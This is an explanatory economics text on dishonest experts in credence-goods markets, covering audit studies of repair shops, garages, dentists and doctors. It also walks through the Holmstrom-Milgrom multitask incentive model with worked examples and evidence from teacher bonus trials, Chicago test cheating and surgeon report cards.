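The effect was larger in computer repair. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets*, sent identical computers with one faulty memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. The average price was 70 euros when clients asked for a bill and 129 euros when they asked for a bill for their insurer. The university's IT department then inspected the machines. About a third of the difference came from unnecessary parts and services, which only the supposedly insured clients received. The rest came from working time that the shops billed for but probably never spent.

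Looking up the problem first can raise a client's bill if the client gets the diagnosis wrong. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this at 117 German shops with laptops whose memory modules they had loosened. The laptops beeped and wouldn't start, and a website gave two likely causes for the beeps, the memory or the main board. Shops charged an average of 38 euros when clients offered no diagnosis and 45 euros when they correctly guessed the memory, which is not a significant difference. When clients wrongly guessed the main board, the average was 67 euros, even after the researchers excluded one bill for 450 euros.

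Price limits didn't help either. Clients who set a limit of 50 euros paid 47 on average, and about a third of them paid more than the limit. Those who set a limit of 200 euros paid 87 on average. The wrong guess and the high limit also led more shops to claim they had done unrelated work, in 10 of 46 cases compared with 5 of 71 in the other groups. A client who relies on the website can't tell which of its two suggestions is right, so on average he is better off not telling the shop his guess.

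Online ratings were more useful. In a second round with 58 shops in Berlin, those with below-median ratings charged 60 euros on average, and the better-rated ones charged 43. Reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Clients can judge both, and both seem to go together with honest billing, which clients can't judge. Better ratings went with lower prices only for reviews that Yelp classed as reliable. Among the others, more praise went with higher prices.

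Car repair produced worse results. In a study published in 2012, Henry Schneider made 91 garage visits with a car that had a loose battery cable, a missing tail-light and too little coolant. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases and missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80%. On some visits Schneider said he lived nearby and wanted a regular mechanic, and on others he had moving boxes in the car and said he was leaving town. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnostic fee from about $60 to $38 but didn't improve the diagnosis or the recommended repairs.

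German garages did better on a narrower test. The country's automobile association visited 134 of them, and only 4.5% charged for a repair they hadn't done. Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel found more of this overcharging among garages close to a motorway exit, which get more one-time customers, and among garages in financial trouble.

Dentists are the hardest of these experts to audit because researchers can't damage a tooth for a test and then undo the damage. In a study published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel instead sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. More than one in four recommended treatment anyway. On some visits the patient mentioned that he had put his X-ray online and was waiting for other dentists' opinions. Kerschbamer and colleagues note that this reduced overtreatment only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically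 significant.

### Better-informed clients and different incentives

Undertreatment was the main problem in the laboratory, but overtreatment seems to be the main problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and the prices set for them may reward the larger treatment. Their diagnoses are uncertain, patients can sue for too little care, and insurers usually pay the bill.

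Researchers can rarely plant an illness, so one benchmark they use instead is the care that doctors receive as patients. According to a Swiss study that Dulleck and colleagues cite second-hand, ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. In a 2016 study, Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers who weren't. Such comparisons don't require agreement on the right treatment for each patient, but they rely on the two groups having similar needs and preferences.

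Estate agents provide a similar benchmark when they sell their own homes. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson reported in 2008 that agents' homes around Chicago sold for about 3.7% more than clients' comparable homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. An agent keeps all of any increase in the price of her own home but only a small share of an increase in a client's, so she has reason to wait for a better offer herself while advising the client to accept an early one.

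A third approach is to change the expert's incentives and keep the client the same. In an experiment published in 2014, Fangwen Lu told doctors that a patient was or wasn't insured, and that he would or wouldn't buy the prescribed drugs from them. Doctors who expected a share of the proceeds wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share treated both groups alike. If doctors had only wanted to give insured patients better drugs, they should have done so whether or not they shared in the proceeds.

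In a 2016 study, Jishnu Das and colleagues sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to Indian doctors who worked both in public clinics and in their own private practices. The doctors examined the patients more thoroughly in their private practices and gave the correct treatment more often. They had the same knowledge in both places, so ignorance can't explain the difference. The problem in the public clinics was low effort rather than overcharging.

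### Fraud and honest error

Schneider's garage audit probably found both lies and honest mistakes. A mechanic who misses a loose battery cable loses an easy sale, so many of the missed defects look more like carelessness than fraud. It is harder to tell whether the unnecessary repairs were fraud or mistakes.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. The Austrian computer shops were presumably no less competent when a client mentioned insurance, so mistakes can't explain why they charged 129 euros instead of 70. But this method measures only the cheating that insurance adds, not how much of the 70 euros was charged honestly.

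In *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) studied honest error directly in an experiment with 576 students. Clients had a major problem 40% of the time. Some experts received a diagnosis that was always correct, and others one that was correct 70% of the time. Experts had to pay 50 in compensation to any client they undertreated. Given the costs, following the diagnosis was always best for the expert and client combined.

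An expert who faithfully follows a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time overtreats 30% of the clients with minor problems and undertreats 30% of those with major ones. An auditor who saw only the treatments might mistake her for a fraud. Her overtreatment rate is about the same as the rate of unnecessary repairs in Schneider's garages, but this doesn't show that the mechanics there were honest.

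Uncertainty also gives an expert a reason to ignore her own diagnosis. If a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time indicates a minor problem, there is still a 22% chance that the problem is major. If she provides the minor treatment, she will therefore pay an average of 11 in compensation. With equal markups, the major treatment earns her the same profit without that risk, so she deliberately overtreats to protect herself. This differs somewhat from the fraud in the basic model.

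Experts with the perfect diagnosis followed it 77% of the time, so in 23% of cases they knew exactly what the client needed and provided something else. Those with the imperfect diagnosis followed it 70% of the time. Prices strongly influenced whether experts followed the diagnosis. Across both groups, they did so in 84% of cases when the minor treatment had the higher markup and in 64% when the major one did.

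A third group of experts could choose how accurate their diagnosis would be. A perfect diagnosis cost 10, while a solved problem was worth 150 to the client. Experts chose the perfect diagnosis only 14% of the time, and 18% of the time they chose no diagnosis and had to guess. Insurance made them spend slightly less on diagnosis, and those who had shown more concern for others in an earlier test spent more. An expert who chooses not to look is partly to blame for a later mistake, even if it is sincere, and an audit can't distinguish that mistake from an innocent one.

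### What audits leave out

Kerschbamer and colleagues wanted to measure fraud without incompetence affecting the results, so they chose a loose memory module, which any competent repairer would see on opening the laptop. When they later asked 30 repair shops about the fault, 28 called it easy or very easy to diagnose. The repair also needed no new parts and cost little compared with the laptop.

The researchers had no exact figure for an honest price. They used the average diagnosis fee, 36 euros, as a rough guide, because pushing the modules back into place takes almost no extra time. By that standard, about 40% of the shops overcharged clients who had offered no diagnosis or price limit, though some of those shops may have charged more because their costs were higher.

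All these audits require researchers to know the right answer in advance, so they cover only the work where mistakes are easiest to establish. They can't show whether experts cheat more or less on difficult cases. An expert might cheat more because nobody could prove it, or less because such cases interest her and attract her colleagues' attention. The audits also don't cover lawsuits or long illnesses, where competent experts may disagree about the right course and the client's own choices affect the outcome.

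## How does the multitask model work, and when should measured work be rewarded weakly?

An employer who pays an expert by results can judge only part of the work, so she can attach a bonus only to that part. In the multitask model, the expert then decides how much effort to put into each part of the job.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers tie pay to results much less often than earlier theory implied they should. One of its main examples is a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech in favour of the basic skills on the test. The model shows that the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

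### The parts of the model

A school (the principal) employs a teacher (the agent), who puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. Her work is worth B to the school and places a burden C on her, expressed in money, and both depend on t₁ and t₂. The school can't observe either effort, and the model doesn't require it to observe B. The school has no measure of t₂, and its only measure of t₁ is a test score, which equals t₁ plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ₁².

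The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a₁ for each point of the score. She is risk-averse, so she dislikes pay that depends on luck, and r measures how much. If the noise in the score is normally distributed with variance σ₁², and her risk aversion takes a standard (exponential) form, this risk is as bad for her as losing ½ × r × σ₁² × a₁² for certain. Doubling a₁ therefore quadruples this loss.

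The school has to make the job worth taking, so it covers her burden and her risk through the fixed wage. That wage only divides the gain between them. The best reward is the one that makes the total as large as possible:

B − C − ½ r σ₁² a₁²

The model assumes that the agent is paid the same amount for every point. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in a 1987 paper that such pay is optimal if the agent works continuously and can watch her results accumulate, given these assumptions about risk and noise. A bonus for reaching a target stops motivating a teacher once she has reached it, whereas a fixed amount per point rewards the next point equally at any time. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit to stretching it beyond that.

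### Finding the best reward

In the reward formula, B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task, and C₁ and C₂ are the burdens of that extra effort. C₁₁ is the rate at which C₁ rises with t₁, and C₂₂ is the rate at which C₂ rises with t₂. C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of extra work on the other. The tasks compete for the teacher's time or energy if C₁₂ is positive, while doing one makes the other easier if it is negative.

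The best reward then follows in four steps:

1. The teacher increases t₁ until C₁ equals a₁. Nobody pays her for t₂, so she stops where C₂ is zero.
2. Suppose the school raises the reward enough for one more small unit of t₁. To keep C₂ at zero, she changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The school gains B₁ on the first task and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ on the second.
3. After both changes, C₁ has risen by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, so the reward must have risen by that amount too.
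4. The extra unit costs the teacher a₁ in effort. The higher reward also adds r σ₁² a₁ × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) to the cost of her risk. The best reward makes these two costs equal to the school's net gain.

Solving for a₁ gives

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r σ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator lowers the reward when the score is noisy, the teacher is very risk-averse, or her effort barely responds to pay.

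Of the model's predictions, the effect of noise has the weakest empirical support. Canice Prendergast questioned it in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002). Studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising have not confirmed that people in riskier conditions get weaker incentives, and some have found the reverse. One possible reason is that in an uncertain business the employer doesn't know what to tell the agent to do, and has to pay for results instead.

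### A worked example

Suppose that an extra unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the school, that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and that r σ₁² is 1. Suppose also that the teacher likes her work up to a point. With a flat wage she puts one unit of effort into each task, because that is where her burden is lowest:

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + C₁₂(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

The table shows the best reward for three values of C₁₂. The last column gives the total gain to school and teacher compared with a flat wage.

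| How the tasks interact | Best reward | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Gain over a flat wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Competing (C₁₂ = 0.5) | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Complementary (C₁₂ = −0.5) | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

If the tasks are independent, noise is the only reason to pay less than the full value of 1. If they compete, the best reward falls to 0.29. Measured effort still rises from 1 to 1.38, but unmeasured effort falls from 1 to 0.81.

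A school that overlooked the competition and kept the reward at 0.50 would get measured effort of 1.67 and unmeasured effort of 0.67, and lose more than half the available gain. Any reward above about 0.57 is worse than a flat wage. If the school paid the full value of 1 for each point, unmeasured effort would fall to 0.33 and the two sides together would be 0.50 worse off than with no bonus.

A better test would help only partly. Even with no noise, the best reward for competing tasks is 0.50, half of what measured effort is worth.

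Measured work should instead be rewarded strongly when the tasks are complementary, meaning that doing one makes the other easier for the worker. A teacher who has drilled her pupils in reading may find it easier to discuss a difficult text with them, so a bonus for reading scores also leads her to do more of the unmeasured work. The reward should then be 0.86, compared with 0.50 for independent tasks. Pupils may also benefit more from discussion once they read well, but that kind of complementarity doesn't enter the formula in the same way, because it doesn't affect how the teacher divides her effort.

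The case for weak rewards also depends on how much effort the agent would make without them. If her burden were lowest at zero effort on both tasks, she would do no unmeasured work under any bonus. The bonus then couldn't displace any, and the best reward for competing tasks would rise back to 0.50. Weak incentives protect unmeasured work only if the agent does some of it unpaid, out of interest, habit or conscience.

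### When a flat wage is best

Home renovations often finish late, which can be disruptive, but their contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor its quality. A homeowner can measure the completion date, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

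In the multitask model of the renovation, the builder's burden depends only on his total hours. He is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed price, and he divides them between speed and care as the owner asks. If the owner offers even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all his hours on speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the fixed price is better than any speed bonus, even if the owner measures the completion date perfectly and the builder doesn't mind risk.

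This result is so extreme because one hour of the builder's work is a perfect substitute for another. In the teacher example, the two kinds of effort are less close substitutes, so a small bonus displaces only a little unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation for the missing clauses. Homeowners often change their plans during the work, and a change would void the deadline.

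A flat wage can also be best if the unmeasured work is valuable enough. Suppose that the teacher's tasks compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and that a unit of higher-order thinking is worth 2 to the school instead of 1. The top line of the formula is then 1 − 2 × 0.5, so the best reward is zero. If higher-order thinking is worth more than 2, the formula gives a negative reward, which means deducting pay for good scores. But the teacher could easily avoid the deduction by letting her pupils fail, so the school's best remaining option is a flat wage.

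In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström summarized the point as "Don't incentivize competing tasks." An employer who wants more of one task can pay more for it or pay less for tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task the employer wants more of, only the second option is available.

### Separate jobs and other remedies

The test bonus does harm because the same teacher is responsible for both kinds of teaching. A school could instead employ one teacher for basic skills, with a large bonus, and another for higher-order thinking, on a salary. The bonus then couldn't lead the first teacher to neglect higher-order thinking, because teaching it would be the second teacher's job.

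In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers and many small tasks, the employer should assign each task to only one worker. Rewarding a task exposes whoever does it to the noise in its measurement, so sharing a rewarded task would expose both workers. The employer should also make the two jobs differ as much as possible in how easy their tasks are to measure. The worker with the most easily measured tasks should get strong incentives and will work harder, while the other should get weaker incentives and an easier job.

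A garage, for example, might pay one mechanic a salary to diagnose cars and another a piece rate to fit parts. The first mechanic would then have no financial reason to recommend a cooler over a gasket, so dividing the work would also help reduce overtreatment.

But many tasks can't be divided. The mechanic who fits a part decides how fast and how carefully to work, and an employer can't assign the speed and the care to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks. The model also assumes that measurement errors on different tasks are independent. If the same luck affects several tasks, an employer may have another reason to give them to different people, because comparing the workers' results would partly correct for it.

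Employers can also use rules. It is easier to ban personal phone calls than to limit them to 2% of working hours, and a ban makes paid work more attractive by comparison, without any bonus. The model predicts the strictest rules where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives her a reason to work.

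Ownership is another remedy. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentives at the time, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to who owns the long-term value of the business. A franchisee who neglects the building or the customers' goodwill loses her own money, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to make her neglect them. They also cite studies finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model whether the firms wanted to protect goodwill or to stop salespeople from selling other companies' products, and the studies don't show which.

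In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his career moved from models concerned only with pay for performance to models in which firms make extensive use of nonfinancial instruments.

### Noise and distortion

The reward formula contains two unrelated reasons for caution, which are that the test score is partly luck and that it leaves out half of the job. A second line of research calls the first fault noise and the second distortion. The economist Jörg Budde traces this research to a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, and points out that distortion is absent from models in which the agent has only one task.

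In George Baker's 1992 model, the agent learns something about each case that the principal doesn't know, and the performance measure doesn't always respond to effort in the cases where effort is most valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that this kind of hidden knowledge is mathematically a multitask problem, because effort in each type of case counts as a separate task. For example, a mechanic who knows which cars have a broken cooler decides separately how much care to give those cars and the others. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker uses a multitask model to describe any performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk.

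Distortion is the angle between two vectors, one for how much each kind of teaching is worth to the school and one for how much each raises the test score. An extra unit of either basic skills or higher-order thinking is worth 1 to the school, so the first vector is (1, 1). An extra unit of basic skills raises the score by 1 and an extra unit of higher-order thinking doesn't raise it at all, so the second vector is (1, 0). The first points diagonally up and to the right and the second points right, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

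Suppose for now that the tasks are independent and equally demanding. The teacher then adds effort in the direction of the test's arrow. A larger bonus makes her add more effort, but doesn't change how she divides it between the tasks. If there is no noise, the best bonus achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the test's arrow and the school's. That share is 50% for this test. It rises to 90% for a test with the vector (2, 1), which gives some credit for higher-order thinking and is 18 degrees from the school's arrow. A measure at right angles to the school's arrow achieves none of the gain.

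Opportunities to manipulate the score increase the angle. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to statewide test questions to improve her performance rating. Leaking answers is in effect a third task, worth nothing to the school. If it raises the score as much as honest teaching does and takes equal effort, the school's vector is (1, 1, 0) and the test's is (1, 0, 1). The angle between them is now 60 degrees, and the achievable share drops from 50% to 25%.

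### Why more data cures only noise

Noise reduces the achievable share by a separate factor. If G is the length of the measure's arrow, the share becomes

cos²(angle) × G² / (G² + r σ²)

Averaging several independent readings reduces the variance σ² and so brings the second factor closer to 1. It leaves the angle unchanged.

The test has the vector (1, 0) and r σ² = 1. A head teacher's overall impression of the same teacher's work has the vector (1, 1), so it isn't distorted, but it is much noisier, with r σ² = 6. The table shows how much of the possible gain the school gets from each measure as it averages more readings.

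| Independent readings | Test score | Head teacher's impression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 57% |
| 20 | 48% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% |

If a school could take only one reading, it would have no reason to prefer the test score or the head teacher's impression. With four readings, the impression is clearly better, and no number of further tests would make the score as good. But the readings have to be independent. If the head teacher simply likes confident teachers, twenty visits will repeat the same mistake, and teachers may start to work on their confidence.

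The simple angle also assumes that the teacher's tasks don't compete. When they do, a bonus for the test leads her to cut back on higher-order thinking, so her effort moves further from what the school wants. In the worked example, a noiseless test achieves 25% of the possible gain when the tasks compete, as if the angle were 60 degrees, and 75% when they are complementary, as if the angle were 30 degrees. The distortion therefore depends on whether the tasks compete or complement each other for the person doing them, as well as on the measure itself.

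Before tying a teacher's pay to test scores, a school needs to know whether the effort that raises the scores also raises the value of her work. A strong correlation between a measure and what the principal values doesn't show this. Pupils with educated parents may get high scores and also do well in later life. Scores would then predict success even if nothing the teacher did to raise them helped anyone later.

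*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) applies the multitask model to an employer who doesn't know how much each task contributes to profit and tries to learn it from past contracts and results. An ordinary regression of profit on measured effort gives the wrong answer because the measurements are noisy. Zuo instead uses differences between past contracts, which affect agents' effort but are unrelated to the measurement errors. With enough data, the employer can then find a nearly optimal contract. But the method needs a signal for every task, and each signal has to be right on average. Zuo leaves biased signals to future research.

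### Changing the measure

If a measure is distorted, the school can replace it or add a second measure that is distorted differently. Suppose the school also grades a long essay, which responds to both kinds of teaching but more to higher-order thinking, with the vector (1, 2). The average of (1, 0) and (1, 2) is (1, 1), so rewarding the test and the essay equally would give the teacher the right mix of incentives, though neither measure would do so alone. Her pay would, however, vary with the noise in both measures.

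This works neatly because there are only two tasks. In a job with fifty tasks, a few measures can give the right mix only if some combination of them happens to match what the principal values. The principal also has to know how much each task is worth to choose the weights, and may not have thought of every task. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare such gaps in contracts with gaps in AI reward functions, which they consider routine and largely unavoidable.

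If no better measure is available, it may help to report the existing one less precisely. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) studies agents, such as online sellers, who can improve their product or spend effort on window dressing, which raises a platform's indicator without adding value. Buyers see only the rating the platform derives from the indicator, and they pay accordingly.

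If sellers can only make productive effort, and better scores are always stronger evidence of it, the platform gets the most effort by publishing exact scores. When sellers can also engage in window dressing, hiding some scores can work better. If the indicator becomes steadily more informative about one kind of effort relative to the other as scores rise, the best rating gives exact scores over part of the range and lumps together those at the top or the bottom. A seller whose score falls in the lumped part gains nothing by raising it slightly. Which end the platform should lump depends partly on whether window dressing mainly raises scores or mainly spreads them out.

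## What happens when only part of an expert's work is rewarded?

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for one part of a job will reduce the effort people put into the rest if the tasks compete, and increase it if one task makes the other easier. Testing this on real workers requires measuring both rewarded and unrewarded work. Teachers are convenient subjects because researchers can give pupils a second exam that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

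### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in a randomly chosen half of 100 primary schools in western Kenya. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared the two halves over the programme's two years. The prizes depended on each school's average score in the district exams for grades 4 to 8, so teachers at the same school won or lost together. Winners got household goods or a suit, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary.

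By the second year, the score that determined the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) Most of the prize schools' gain came from more pupils sitting the exam and had little to do with learning. To stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave very low marks to those who missed the exam. Over the seven subjects, an absent pupil counted as about 13 points out of 100, while pupils who sat the exam averaged 38, so each extra pupil who turned up added about 25 points, or roughly two standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, and Glewwe and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about two thirds of the gain, with better marks accounting for the rest.

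The charity also set its own English and maths exams, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, most of their questions required pupils to write an answer instead of choosing one, and the prize schools did no better on them than the other schools. Teachers in the prize schools missed work as often as teachers elsewhere. Three quarters of those interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils reported no difference. The prize schools did increase exam coaching, which Kenyan teachers typically give in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays.

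*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a better result from a trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus based on her pupils' average improvement in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all teachers in a school shared the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The last 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

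After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead in both rewarded subjects, and also in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 200 with bonuses, 100 without |
| What teachers were rewarded for | School's average exam score, counting absent pupils | Average improvement in maths and language |
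| Effect on the rewarded measure | +0.22, about two thirds of it from higher participation | +0.27 in maths, +0.17 in language |
| Effect on unrewarded tests | About zero in English and maths | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |
| What teachers did differently | More exam coaching | More extra classes, practice tests and homework, by their own account |

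*(Effects are in standard deviations, after two years.)*

The Indian gains don't appear to come from drilling. Pupils improved as much on new questions as on ones repeated from earlier tests, and as much on questions that presented a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way as on textbook exercises. The bonuses also raised scores more than twice as much as an extra teacher or a grant for materials did, though those cost at least as much.

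### Why the two trials differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked where the gains in science and social studies came from. Once they allowed for how much each pupil had improved in maths and language, pupils in the bonus schools did no better in the other subjects than pupils elsewhere. So the teachers probably didn't teach science any differently, but their pupils had become better at reading and arithmetic, which helped them in other lessons. The language score therefore captured only part of the benefit of language teaching, and the test was a better measure of what the school wanted than its list of subjects would suggest.

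Kenyan teachers had an easier way to raise their score, which was to get more pupils to take the exam. Their scheme penalised absence, which was a sensible safeguard against one form of manipulation but made this other one very profitable. The Indian scheme gave teachers less reward for raising exam attendance. In its first year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, so a teacher who persuaded him to attend gained only as much as his marks had risen. Test participation was about the same with and without bonuses.

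Neither trial found that unrewarded work suffered. One reason may be that teachers were doing too little of it for a bonus to displace much. About a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were actively teaching. In Kenya about a fifth were absent from school, and others were in the staff room when they should have been in class. Teachers also seem to have done the extra coaching largely in their free time, so it didn't have to replace ordinary lessons.

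The trials differed in other ways that could matter. The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools, typically with 12 teachers, about half of whom taught the grades that counted. Indian schools had about three teachers each, and after two years individual bonuses there had produced gains of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses, a difference that is only marginally significant. Glewwe and colleagues mention teacher training as another possible explanation, and suggest that weak collective incentives may encourage low-effort tricks while strong individual ones encourage real teaching.

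The results may also be closer than they look. The Kenyan estimate for the unrewarded exams is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from about −0.14 to +0.11, and the top of that range is roughly what Indian pupils gained in science. Even the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded exams in Kenya isn't statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues accept that they can't rule out moderate gains in real learning, but they can show that most of the rise in the prize score came from something else.

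Bonuses sometimes fail to raise even the score they reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on what pupils learned.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Both trials took precautions against cheating. In India, outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and had the papers marked under supervision. The researchers found only two cases of cheating in two years. In Kenya, teachers at one school colluded with the exam monitors. Chicago's public schools were less careful, and some teachers supervised their own pupils' tests.

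Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating in test answers from more than 35,000 Chicago classrooms between 1993 and 1999. They looked for classes with two warning signs. One was a large jump in scores followed by little progress or a decline the next year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils correctly answering the same run of hard questions. Either can happen without cheating, but in honest classrooms the two are almost unrelated. The number of classes showing both, beyond what chance would produce, is therefore a measure of cheating.

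By this measure, teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when Jacob and Levitt tested their method on answer sheets they had altered themselves, it caught fewer than 60% of the cases in which they had corrected six answers for half the class.

Cheating increased when the tests began to matter more. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. In classes with weak results, each policy raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Cheating did not increase in classes with average or good results, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy. The incentives were fairly mild, since no elementary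 school on probation was closed and restaffed in this period, and holding pupils back had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt retest over 100 classrooms under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows pupils' reading gains since the previous year, as measured by the original test and by the retest a few weeks later.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
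|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

*(Gains are in the test's own score units. The random group combines reading and maths.)*

On the original test, the teachers suspected of cheating looked like the best in the city. The retest showed that their pupils had made about as much progress as a random group, while the pupils of the apparently good teachers kept all their gains. Anyone who used the original scores to choose teachers to copy would have picked many of the wrong ones.

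Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Cheating was about 50% more likely when teachers supervised their own pupils, and 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. Jacob and Levitt think that proper safeguards could largely stop such cheating at a fairly low cost. They are less hopeful about manipulation in general, because schools have many other ways to influence a score. For example, some school districts in Virginia put more calories in school lunches on the days of important tests, according to a study cited by Glewwe and colleagues.

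### Surgeons who can choose their patients

Doctors can improve a published score by choosing whom to treat. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for each surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures that November. Nobody paid surgeons for a low death rate, but a few unlucky deaths could do lasting damage to a surgeon's reputation.

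The states adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more about him than any database records, so she can still lower her adjusted rate by turning away people who are sicker than their records show. Suppose she has 100 candidates for surgery. Ninety are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying after the operation. Ten are very ill, with a 20% risk of dying if she operates and a 40% risk if she doesn't. If the state's adjustment treats all 100 the same and she operates on everyone, her death rate is 3.8%. If she refuses the ten, it falls to 2%, but the expected number of deaths among the 100 rises from 3.8 to 5.8.

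A study that looked only at patients who had surgery would count this as an improvement. Several studies of New York did this and concluded that the report cards had greatly improved care. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by studying elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons have no influence over who has a heart attack. The study used records of almost 1.8 million such patients from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

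After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital stays and costs in the year before surgery were about 4% to 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year also rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

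Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is less clear. The death rate of these sicker patients rose by about 0.8 points if the report cards took effect in both states in 1993, but there was no significant change if they took effect in New York in 1991.

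The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as the better ones, received a larger share of the sickest patients. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. But hospital spending rose for both sicker and healthier patients, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off overall. Their conclusion covers only the first few years. They mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals also took steps to improve their care, which might have benefited patients later.

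### When unrewarded work suffers

Unrewarded work suffered after the surgical report cards, stayed about the same in Kenya and produced better results in India. The Chicago study doesn't show what happened to unrewarded work, because Jacob and Levitt measured falsified scores and not the teaching that the tests left out. Glewwe and colleagues review other American studies of school testing, most of which found gains concentrated on the rewarded test. In Kentucky, for example, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards and by much less on another test.

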